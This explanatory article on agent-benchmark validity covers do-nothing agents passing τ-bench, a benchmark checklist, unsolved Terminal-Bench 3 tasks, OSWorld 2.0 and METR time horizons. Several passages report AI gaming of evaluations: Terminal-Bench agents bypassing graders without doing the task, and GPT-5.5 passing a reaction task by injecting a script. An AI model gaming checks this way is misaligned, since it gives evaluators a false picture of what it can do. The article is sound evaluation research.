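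An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. Real agents compare even worse when they have to succeed repeatedly. τ-bench reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each attempt at a task has only a 41% chance of passing four in a row. The agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for any k. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, kept a leaderboard for the original version, on which the best airline agent passed 22.5% of tasks in all four attempts.

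A second trivial agent, which sends the customer everything in the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Its messages contain any text the grader might check for.

Subtracting 38 points from an agent's score would not correct it, because only agents that leave the database unchanged pass these tasks automatically. An agent that wrongly cancels the ticket still fails. The fault therefore helps agents that give up easily more than agents that attempt the task and make mistakes.

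Such a fault could make scores rise steeply as tasks get harder. Suppose someone split the 50 airline tasks into an easy tier and a hard tier of 25 each, and put all 19 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing in the hard tier, because the agent has to recognise a request that it must refuse. An agent that does nothing would score 0% on the easy tier and 76% on the hard one.

### The agentic benchmark checklist

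Zhu and colleagues built a 43-item checklist based on faults like this one and on existing good practice. Ten items concern task validity, 20 outcome validity and 13 how developers report results. The table summarises the first two groups.

| Type of validity | Subject | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tools | State tool versions, keep outside services available, and detect outages |
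| Task | Environment | Clear data left from earlier runs, keep answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the setup |
| Task | Implementation | Verify the stored answers, confirm that every task is solvable, supply an automatic reference solution, and investigate odd results in trial runs |
| Outcome | Text matching | Accept equivalent wording, handle words such as "not", and prevent success by guessing or by listing every possible answer |
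| Outcome | Judging models | Measure the judge's accuracy and consistency, and protect it from manipulation |
| Outcome | Code tests | Check the quality of the tests, cover unusual inputs, and remove results that vary between runs |
| Outcome | Final states | Accept every valid end state, look for unwanted changes elsewhere, and make the required state too complex to reach by accident |
| Outcome | Reasoning and quality scores | State the required answer format, and choose measures that an agent cannot raise without doing the task |

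When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, τ-bench satisfied all ten task-validity items but only four of the eight outcome-validity items that applied to it. Yet they also use the do-nothing agent as their main example of poor task validity. The agent's success involves both kinds of fault, since it needs no knowledge of ticketing rules and the grader accepts an outcome in which the customer never got an answer. A full score on one part of the checklist is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is free of the faults that part covers.

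One reporting item is to publish the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, did anything similar. It reported how well a search engine performed. Six of the ten had an automatic reference solution.

The checklist also helped Zhu and colleagues repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For one type of attack, its grader had counted a trace in a log as proof that the attack had worked, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

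### Whether τ-bench was repaired

UIUC Kang Lab, the research group behind the checklist, wrote a patch for τ-bench. According to the lab's code page, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, an agent that does nothing no longer scores as high as 38% with the patch applied.

Sierra has since released two successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench. Its announcement of the second, *𝜏³-Bench*, describes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, including fixes for wrong expected actions and loose grading criteria, but does not mention the do-nothing agent.

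The fault was still present in November 2026. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks that they describe as part of τ²-bench. On 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution does not change the database. On 23 of those, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Sierra introduced the banking tasks with τ³-bench, so the audit probably used a version that included the corrections.

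The share of tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing may even have grown. The documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists 97 banking tasks in τ³-bench. If the audit included all of them, it covered 49 airline tasks, and doing nothing earned full marks on 47% of those airline tasks.

Correcting wrong answers could have caused such an increase. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page about a cleaned-up set of 26 of the original airline tasks, explains why the other 24 were removed. Some of them expected the agent to cancel a flight that the policy does not allow it to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Once someone corrects the expected answer to "no change", an agent that does nothing passes the task.

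Grading what the agent tells the customer would distinguish a refusal from silence. τ²-bench already has a component that does this, using a judging model to assess statements about the conversation, but Zhang and colleagues found that it doesn't count towards the score on any task. Counting it would stop agents from passing by staying silent, but would introduce some judging errors.

### Reference-solution and empty-solution runs

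Two of the easiest tests of a grader are to run the author's reference solution and to submit nothing. If the reference solution fails, the task may be a forced failure. If the empty submission passes, the task is a free pass for at least one agent with no ability. ERP-Bench, described earlier, passed both tests.

A reference run can fail even when the task is not broken. When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions of 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, 22 failed their own tests, 10 gave no verdict and one task's environment could not be built. They treated all 33 as problems with their own setup and excluded the tasks rather than counting them as defective.

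An empty run exposes only graders that accept doing nothing. To find graders that accept other incorrect solutions, Zhang and colleagues made small changes to the τ²-bench reference solutions. Removing one step or slightly shifting one value gives a "near-miss" that the grader should reject. Adding a harmless lookup gives an equivalent solution that it should accept. The graders accepted every equivalent solution, but on 33 tasks they accepted at least one near-miss despite rejecting the empty run. On those tasks, they rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses. Of the 146 graders, 89 (61%) passed every test.

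The graders of Terminal-Bench 4.0 did better. They rejected the empty run on all 33 remaining tasks, but on six they accepted a deliberately damaged result that people later judged to be wrong.

### Terminal-Bench 3: tasks that no agent passed

A score curve can also be flat because every score is zero. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined the records kept while contributors were building Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Of the 639 tasks with scores, 125 had no passes from any agent in an ordinary attempt. This count excludes 4,668 trials in which the agent was told to pass by any available route.

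A score of zero could mean that a task is too hard for current agents or that nobody can pass it as supplied. To separate these cases, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues asked the following questions in order and gave each task the first label that fitted:

1. Does the reference solution fail? If so, the task has a broken reference solution (14 tasks).
2. Do infrastructure failures account for at least half of the failed ordinary attempts? If so, the zero says little about the agents (8 tasks).
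3. Is there lasting evidence, independent of the score, that an agent could defeat the check without doing the task? If so, the only known way to pass is a bypass (4 tasks).
4. Is there at least one reference run, and did every such run pass? If so, the task is a "certified-unsolved candidate" (78 tasks).
5. Any other task remains unresolved (21 tasks).

The records also include 1,309 empty-solution runs as a control, but these runs do not decide any label. That makes sense for this group, because some agent would probably have passed a task that accepts an empty answer.

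Agents scored zero on two of the tasks for different reasons. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, infrastructure failures ended all 18 ordinary attempts before the agent had done substantial work. On `iron-codex`, the reference solution passed and the infrastructure mostly worked, but agents failed all 33 attempts. In half of those attempts, they produced more than 275,000 tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

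Overall, 47 of the 125 zeros (38%) are not good evidence that agents lack an ability. The largest part of that group is the 21 unresolved tasks. In the published counts, 85 of the 125 tasks have a recorded pass by the reference solution. Excluding six of those for infrastructure failures and one for a bypass leaves exactly the 78 candidates, so none of the unresolved tasks has a recorded reference pass, which may explain why they are unresolved. They may be sound tasks that were not properly tested.

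The order of the questions can affect the labels. A reference solution that fails because of an infrastructure problem gets the first label, even if the task is sound. Results from Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggest this is a real risk, so some of the 14 broken reference solutions might work in another setup. The cut-off for infrastructure failures matters less, since nearby values changed the labels of only one to three tasks.

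### How much the 78 candidates show

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues do not claim that the 78 tasks are inherently hard. Only 25 have two or more reference runs, and the other 53 depend on a single run. A reference solution that works half the time would have a 50% chance of passing one run and a 25% chance of passing two.

Results seem to vary rarely between runs, at least in other benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues ran 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each, verdicts changed on two. Terminal tasks may be less stable because many depend on more complicated environments.

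Running the author's reference solution more times would not reveal overspecified tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, because it would pass every time. Independently written solutions would be a better test, and Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend collecting them.

Agents may also have a small chance of passing a task even if they have no recorded passes on it. The 639 tasks averaged 33 ordinary attempts each. If agents had a 5% chance of passing a task on each attempt, they would still fail all 33 about 18% of the time.

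Faults in a task can cause much of a very low score. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks before and after the benchmark's maintainers revised them. The pass rates on three tasks rose from 5% to 67%, 69% and 80%, so agents could usually do them once the faults were fixed. The pass rate on another task rose from 0% to only 7%, so it was hard for those agents even after the repair. Repairs can also lower scores. The pass rate on one task fell from 53% to 37% because a broken setup had left its grader without the correct answer, and the grader had been accepting wrong outputs.

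### Pass rates of rejected tasks

The Terminal-Bench 3 records also include 555 proposed changes that the maintainers closed without accepting. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to read the review discussions and assign each proposal one main reason for rejection. The table shows the average honest pass rate for six of the reasons.

| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
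| Too easy | 0.64 |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 0.45 |
| Grader that an agent can bypass | 0.41 |
| Broken, or results vary between runs | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous or missing information | 0.17 |
| Tests fitted too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 0.10 |

Ambiguous tasks and broken tasks have almost the same average pass rate, although they need different repairs. A sound but difficult task could easily have a pass rate of 0.17 too. Tasks whose grader an agent can bypass average 0.41, so on a leaderboard they would look like sound tasks of medium difficulty.

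The 0.64 average for easy tasks is less informative than it looks. Reviewers may have rejected those tasks because agents passed them so often, which would itself explain the high average. The same applies to tasks rejected as too hard.

Of the 349 rejected proposals whose tasks agents attempted, about 42% had a pass rate of 0.2 or less. A developer who kept tasks only because agents failed them would have accepted many that reviewers rejected. The reasons given for rejection are approximate, because a language model read each discussion once and chose a single reason even when a task had several faults.

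Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also looked for a measure of difficulty that does not rely on pass rates alone. For each of 346 tasks with at least one honest pass, they found the fewest output tokens used in a successful attempt. The median of these minimums was 24,829 tokens for the 217 tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for the 129 they passed more often. If one task is picked at random from each group, the rarely passed task has the higher minimum 75% of the time.

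Part of that difference may arise because a task with more successful attempts has more chances to include an unusually short one. If successful attempts at every task were equally likely to take any number of tokens from 10,000 to 50,000, the shortest of two would average about 23,300 tokens and the shortest of 20 about 11,900. That would produce a gap of roughly the observed size even though successful attempts at both groups of tasks took equally long on average. Comparing the median length of successful attempts would avoid this problem.

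## OSWorld 2.0: tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents

Even with accurate labels and fair grading, a difficulty curve can be flat because models and people struggle with different tasks. In that case the flat curve is a finding about the models, and changing the labels or dropping the tasks that don't fit would hide it.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OSWORLD 2.0*, compare how difficult 108 desktop computer tasks are for people and for agents. The agent uses ordinary programs and copies of web services such as email and banking. In one task, it files an expense claim, which requires reading the reimbursement policy, matching receipts to bank charges, finding an employee number in an old report and responding to an email that arrives partway through. The agent sees the screen only through screenshots and has up to 500 steps.

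The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. An agent earns a partial score for the checkpoints it meets and completes the task only if it meets them all. The best agent in the paper, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

The difficulty labels are estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. Two annotators timed each task independently, and each recorded a range. The label is the geometric mean of the midpoints of the two ranges. If one annotator recorded 10 to 30 minutes and the other 30 to 60, the midpoints would be 20 and 45, and the label would be √(20 × 45) = 30 minutes. Tasks under 30 minutes count as easy for people, those from 30 minutes to 2 hours as medium, and longer ones as hard.

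A task is rated easy for agents if the mean partial score of five models is above 0.7, and hard if the mean is below 0.3.

| Time for a skilled person | Tasks | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 76.3% |

Longer tasks are therefore harder for agents, but many short tasks are hard for them too. Only 11.1% of the tasks that are easy for people are easy for agents.

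### Nine easy tasks

Yuan and colleagues do not state how many tasks are in each tier, but the sizes in the table are the only ones that add up to 108 and produce all the published percentages. By those sizes, the human-easy tier has nine tasks, of which one is easy for agents, four are medium and four are hard. However, the paper reports that agents used 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the human-easy tasks. No whole number of tasks out of nine gives that percentage, so that comparison may group the tasks differently.

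With nine tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 79% for the share that is hard for agents, and from under 1% to 48% for the share that is easy for them. Current agents fail some short tasks, but this sample is too small to show how common such tasks are. A trend test across all three tiers, like the one applied to IndiaFinBench, gives z = 2.2, so the human labels carry some information about how hard tasks are for agents.

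The cut-off of 0.7 also makes it difficult for any task to count as easy for agents. The paper gives detailed scores for five models, two of which, Qwen 3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3, have average partial scores of only about 22%. If the comparison uses these five models and the two weakest score 0.22 on a task, the other three would need to average 1.02, which is more than full marks, to bring the mean to 0.7. Yuan and colleagues call the cut-offs illustrative, and comparing average scores in each tier would avoid the problem.

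The share of tasks that agents complete in full gives another view, with larger groups at the short end.

| Time for a skilled person | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
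| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Completion rates are nearly flat for tasks up to a little over two hours long. Claude Opus 4.7 loses about 3 points between the first group and the third, which is less than one task. On longer tasks, completion falls to nearly zero. Bundling may explain some of that drop if longer tasks have more checkpoints, but the paper does not report the number of checkpoints by task length.

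### Moving pop-ups and media files

Yuan and colleagues attribute the mismatch on short tasks to the demands these tasks place on an agent that works from screenshots. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks, and by then the button has moved. Their second example is checking an edited video or image, which a person can do by watching or looking.

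The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Each task has tags for up to ten challenges, including "streaming interaction" (the screen changes between looking and acting) and "multimodal editing" (the task involves images, video, audio or 3D models). A test would compare tasks of similar length with and without each tag. The paper gives scores by tag but doesn't break them down further by human difficulty, so it doesn't show how many of the nine easy tasks have either tag.

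The scores by tag give the explanation mixed support. Averaged over the five models, the partial score is 21% on streaming tasks and 34% on multimodal editing, compared with about 37% on all tasks. Streaming tasks are clearly harder on average, but there are only six of them, and results vary widely between models. GPT-5.5 completed half of the six, compared with 13% of the whole benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none.

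Some of that success came from a shortcut. In one streaming task, the dinosaur game built into Chrome, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script that read the screen's pixels and pressed the keys. Yuan and colleagues do not count this as evidence that the model can react in time. In the hotel task, however, they judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had dealt with the moving advertisement and gone on to the checkout.

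Grading faults could also make short tasks look hard for agents. Two people completed every task during quality checks, so impossible tasks are unlikely, but some scoring problems remained. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 found that a bank certificate fell short of the required amount, asked for a new one and submitted the application, but lost marks because the grader compared values incorrectly. GPT-5.5 also labelled the runs of four models, with people checking its labels. Depending on the model, it labelled 31% to 43% of runs as ones where a mismatch between the task and the recorded or scored state had plausibly contributed to failure. If such problems are common among the nine easy tasks, they account for part of the apparent gap between how hard those tasks are for people and for agents.

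### Hard for a solver and hard for a model

Logic puzzles allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can build them to specification and know the right answers. In Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the task is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes all of its clauses true. Researchers often rate a formula by its density, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. In randomly generated formulas, density and the work a solving program has to do change together, so either could explain why a model fails more often at certain densities.

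*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separates difficulty for solvers from difficulty for models using formulas built from networks. Each link in a network is either on or off, and each point has a rule requiring an odd or even number of its links to be on. The rules are chosen so that the counts at all the points must add up to an odd number. But each link that is on gets counted twice, once at each end, so the sum is always even and no assignment can satisfy every rule. This contradiction has a short proof on a ladder-shaped network. On a highly interconnected network called an expander, every proof in resolution, the standard proof system, is exponentially long.

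The two kinds of formula have nearly the same density, but the expander formulas are much harder for a solver called Glucose. With about 60 variables, it hit a median of 5,550 dead ends on expander formulas and 117 on ladder formulas. If formulas that are harder for solvers are also harder for language models, the models should do better on the ladder formulas.

| Model | Expander | Ladder | Ladder minus expander |
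|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 38% | +20 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 22% | −32 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30% | 47% | +17 points |

The average gap is 1.7 points, well within what chance could produce. Verma had decided in advance to count the idea as supported only if, among other things, the gap was at least 20 points in two of the three models. The results did not meet this standard.

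This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks. Verma tested the models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because accuracy approaches its minimum on larger ones. At 12 to 24 variables, the expander formulas took Glucose only about 3.5 times as much work, compared with roughly 50 times at the largest size. All the formulas in the table are unsatisfiable, so random guessing would be right half the time, and no model did clearly better than that on either kind. The gaps may therefore reflect when each model tends to answer "unsatisfiable". Llama 4, for example, called almost every random formula satisfiable, whether or not it was.

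A second experiment shows more directly that a model's performance can depend on something irrelevant to difficulty. Verma used formulas that encode the impossible claim that a number of pigeons can each have their own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses leaves the logic and the length of the shortest proof unchanged. Llama 3.3 answered every formula correctly in its usual form but only 6.7% of the shuffled versions. Llama 4 answered none correctly in the usual form and 6.7% of the shuffled versions. Familiar wording or layout can thus make an item easy for one model but not another, and no label based on proof length would predict this difference.

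### Human expectations and later tests

The earlier paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared models' errors with what people expect to be hard. It tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-processing tasks. The study rated each item's difficulty from features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, then used a survey to convert the ratings to the percentage of people expected to fail.

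Accuracy fell on items that people expected to be harder, so human expectations were a useful guide to accuracy. But the models also failed on items that people considered very easy. After correcting for guessing, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level on any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, and little on easy ones.

If a model fails easy items for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as how a question is phrased, those failures flatten the curve in the same way as the forced failures described earlier, even when the difficulty labels are right.

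The newest models in that study date from 2023, and Zhou and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. Later studies suggest that the mismatch depends on the kind of task and model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, the study with difficulty values from real students, found the reverse of the OSWorld 2.0 pattern. More than 90% of its 21 models solved 70.4% of the medical-exam questions that students found hardest. Among the questions students found easiest, most models failed none in medicine and at most 1.3% in the other three exams. The correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.13 in medicine and 0.30 to 0.39 in the other exams. The correlation in medicine is low partly because nearly all the models solved three quarters of the questions, so those questions differed little in difficulty for the models.

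*How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) collected 360 problems, rated at three difficulty levels, from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The ratings correlated strongly with competitors' scores (0.80), and people did worse at each harder level. The accuracy of six language models stayed about the same across the levels.

The difference looks real, but a floor effect could also produce it. The six models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and the Putnam problems were among the hardest in the study. The judging model agrees with human graders 86% of the time. If it accepted 14% of wrong answers, a model that solved nothing would score 14% at every level. Testing stronger models and having people grade a sample of the answers would show whether the curve stays flat.

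On some other tasks, people and models struggle with many of the same items. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation for a set of facts. After adjusting for question length, the correlation between people's and models' accuracy on each problem was 0.67. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, compared with 85% on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved.

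Whether models struggle with the same tasks as people can also depend on the type of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models on deliberately confusing computer code. Small models trained to reason tended to fail the tasks that people failed, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, but the correlation was near zero for models trained to write code or follow instructions. The same benchmark's labels could therefore predict difficulty for one model and not for another.

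### Telling a mismatch from bad labels

The first check is whether people's results get worse as the labeled difficulty rises. These people should not have set the labels, and they should attempt items from every tier. The Putnam ratings pass this check. OSWorld 2.0's labels come from people who worked through the tasks, which is better than guessing, but the paper does not report how closely the two annotators agreed or how long a separate group took.

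The next check is whether different models are least accurate on the same items. *RELIC* (2025), which tests whether models can apply the rules of an invented language, ranks the items by each model's accuracy and correlates the rankings. Most models had similar rankings. The exceptions were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, probably because they tended to accept any string as valid, so their accuracy depended more on whether the string was valid than on how difficult the item was.

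Agreement among models also limits how strongly their results can correlate with people's. A standard formula from test theory is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₕ × Rₘ)

where Rₕ and Rₘ are the reliabilities of the human and model difficulty estimates, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself using other people or other models. If both are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.2 implies a true one of 0.25, which is a real mismatch. If both are 0.3, the same observed figure implies a true correlation of 0.67, and most of the apparent mismatch is noise.

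However, models can agree for bad reasons. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlapped. A wrong stored answer would also make good models fail the same task. Agreement therefore shows that the pattern is not random, but finding its cause still requires reading the failures.

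Reading them can reveal a cause that isn't visible in the scores. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on questions in Swahili rose from 4.5% at low difficulty to 35.7% at medium, while the measure of how consistently it reasoned in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9%. The model had apparently switched to a language it handled better. If so, the rise in accuracy is real, but the medium questions may not be easier than the low ones. Asking the model to reason in that other language at both levels would test this.

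Yuan and colleagues label each agent run "handled" if the agent met the challenge and dealt with it, "blocked" if the challenge caused the failure, and "untested" if the agent never reached the challenge or found a way around it. Other benchmarks could adopt this scheme. Sorting the labels by how difficult the tasks are for people would show whether moving screens and media files block agents on the short tasks.

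The results of the three checks are most useful in combination.

| People's results follow the labels | Models agree on the hard items | What the failures have in common | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A demand of the task, such as quick reactions | Real mismatch |
| No | Yes | The items are hard for people too | Wrong labels |
| Yes | Yes | Correct work that the grader rejects | Faulty grading |
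| Yes | No | Nothing, or a different cause for each model | Noise, a floor, or differences between models |

### Reading the tiers

If some tasks really are easy for people and hard for agents, the labels are not wrong, but the tiers still do not rank tasks by how hard they are for agents. "Easy" in OSWorld 2.0 means that a skilled person needs less than half an hour. The labels help estimate how much time an agent could save, but a company that gave its agents only short tasks could not assume that they would usually succeed. Success on a long task also does not show that an agent can do the short ones.

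Tier scores also depend on which demands the benchmark happens to include, as with the mix of question types in IndiaFinBench. Two benchmarks with the same time limits for their tiers could give quite different curves if, for example, more of the short tasks in one had moving screens.

Developers can keep the human labels and add a second set that describes what each task demands, such as quick reactions, visual checking or tracking many items. Reporting scores by time within each kind of demand would show where length matters and where something else stops the agent. Developers can also group tasks into tiers based on models' own results, but those tiers describe difficulty only for similar models.

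## METR's task suite: measured human time and the slope of the curve

The human times behind OSWorld 2.0's labels come from two annotators per task. METR, whose engineers re-timed six SWE-bench tasks, has tested human time as a difficulty label much more thoroughly. It pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, times them, and checks how models' success rates change with the time people needed. Success falls steeply as human time rises, and METR summarizes the decline as a time horizon, the human time for tasks that a model completes with 50% probability. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

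*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are short tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity and take between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

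METR tries to exclude the bundling described earlier, in which many small exercises are combined into one long one. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task.

### Timing skilled people

The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR labels each task with the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The first suite drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

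Some labels are not measured times. Kwa and colleagues had human attempts for 148 of 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. For RE-Bench, METR fixes the time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. The larger suite that METR has used since January 2026 has a higher share of estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the suite's 228 tasks lacked a valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and have an expert's estimate instead.

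Leaving out failed attempts makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four engineers try a task, two finish in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two give up after 8. The label is 3 hours because it counts only the two who finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

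The times also depend on who does the work. When METR tested people on problems from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted. Multiplying all the times by the same factor would multiply the horizon by that factor, but would not change the order of the tasks or how sharply success falls.

### Success against the logarithm of human time

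METR models the probability that an agent succeeds as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. This is the logistic curve from the first section, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two. In the first study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and tasks from large families of similar tasks got less weight.

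In March 2025 METR reported that the leading models succeeded on nearly 100% of tasks that took people under 4 minutes and on fewer than 10% of tasks that took them more than about 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues also averaged each task's success rate over all their models and compared it with the logarithm of human time. The fitted line had an R² of 0.83 in their chart and about 0.80 in their text, so human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in success rate between tasks. None of the AI benchmark labels examined so far has tracked success rates nearly as closely.

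That figure is partly due to the very wide range of times. When a reader refitted the line without the 66 shortest tasks, R² dropped to 0.51, but the slope barely changed. In both fits, average success fell by 7 or 8 percentage points with each doubling of human time. Over a narrower range, time explains less of the variation in success, even if its effect is just as strong. The shortest tasks are also a different type, each involving a single step, and Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between them and the HCAST tasks. This change in task type may therefore explain part of the fall over the full range, but not the fall within the longer tasks.

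### What the slope β means

Models' reliability shows how the slope works. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the formula gives

β(log h − log t) = 1.386, and therefore h / t = exp(1.386/β)

The 50% horizon is 4 times as long as the 80% horizon when the slope β is 1, and 16 times as long when β is 0.5. In the 2025 results, the 50% horizons were 4 to 6 times as long as the 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

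If the labels hardly separate easy tasks from hard ones, β is close to zero and the horizon becomes meaningless. The table shows this for two models with modestly different pass rates on one-hour tasks, 60% and 40%.

| Slope β | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Horizon of the 60% model | Horizon of the 40% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.3 hours | 27 minutes |
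| 0.1 | About 1 million | 58 hours | 1 minute |

With a slope of 0.1, a 20-point difference in success rate looks like the difference between a minute's work and more than a week's work. With a slope of zero, the success rate is the same at every task length, so there is no length at which it crosses 50%. The horizon is informative only because human time predicts success fairly well on these tasks.

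However, the horizon itself cannot confirm that. For a fixed slope, the best-fitting h is the one at which the predicted and actual numbers of passes are equal after weighting, regardless of which tasks the model passed. Suppose one model passes the three shortest of five tasks and another passes the three longest. With equal weights and the same fixed slope, both get the same horizon, although the second model's results contradict the labels. One critic of METR's chart reproduced its upward trend from models' overall pass rates alone, using a constant slope of 0.7.

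The evidence for the labels is therefore the slope and fit of the curve. If the labels stopped predicting success, a slope estimated from all the models together would fall towards zero. METR usually estimates a separate slope for each model, but in a March 2026 note it found that a single shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative it tried.

### A model that passed no two-to-four-hour tasks

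Critics have also pointed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in March 2025. It passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four. METR's curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, so it predicted too low a success rate for the first group and too high a rate for the second.

The second group had only six tasks. A curve with a 59-minute horizon and a slope between 0.8 and 1 predicts about 26% to 31% success on a task lasting 2 hours 50 minutes, the middle of the group's range on a logarithmic scale. If the model either always passes or always fails a given task, the chance that it would fail all six is between 11% and 17%. Six failures in six tasks are compatible with any true pass rate from zero to about 46%.

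Subject matter may have contributed too. Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity puzzles, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training its model on such puzzles because the skill is dangerous. If so, the drop at two hours is due more to the tasks' subject than to their length, as with the uneven question types in IndiaFinBench.

In reply, a METR employee argued that the long-term trend does not depend on the logistic curve or on these few tasks, because several other curves give a similar trend and the data cover six years of models. This argument supports the trend well, but not the horizon of any one model. The suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving, so passing one or two more of them could change a model's horizon considerably.

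### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

To fit its curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with results from 26 models on all 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and allowed the relationship with human time to curve but not to reverse direction.

The fitted relationship is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A horizon that grows from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents a much smaller gain in ability than one that grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both grow tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

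A ceiling or floor effect cannot explain this flat stretch, because six of the models have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes and so pass some of these tasks and fail others. Their success rates change little across the stretch, while METR's curve keeps falling. Nguyen and Fithian's bending curve fits these models better and changes their horizon estimates substantially, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

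The better fit also holds for tasks that were not used to draw the curve. Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results of each group from the other four. Their estimates beat a straight-line version with one shared slope on all 12 of their measures. For most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the models.

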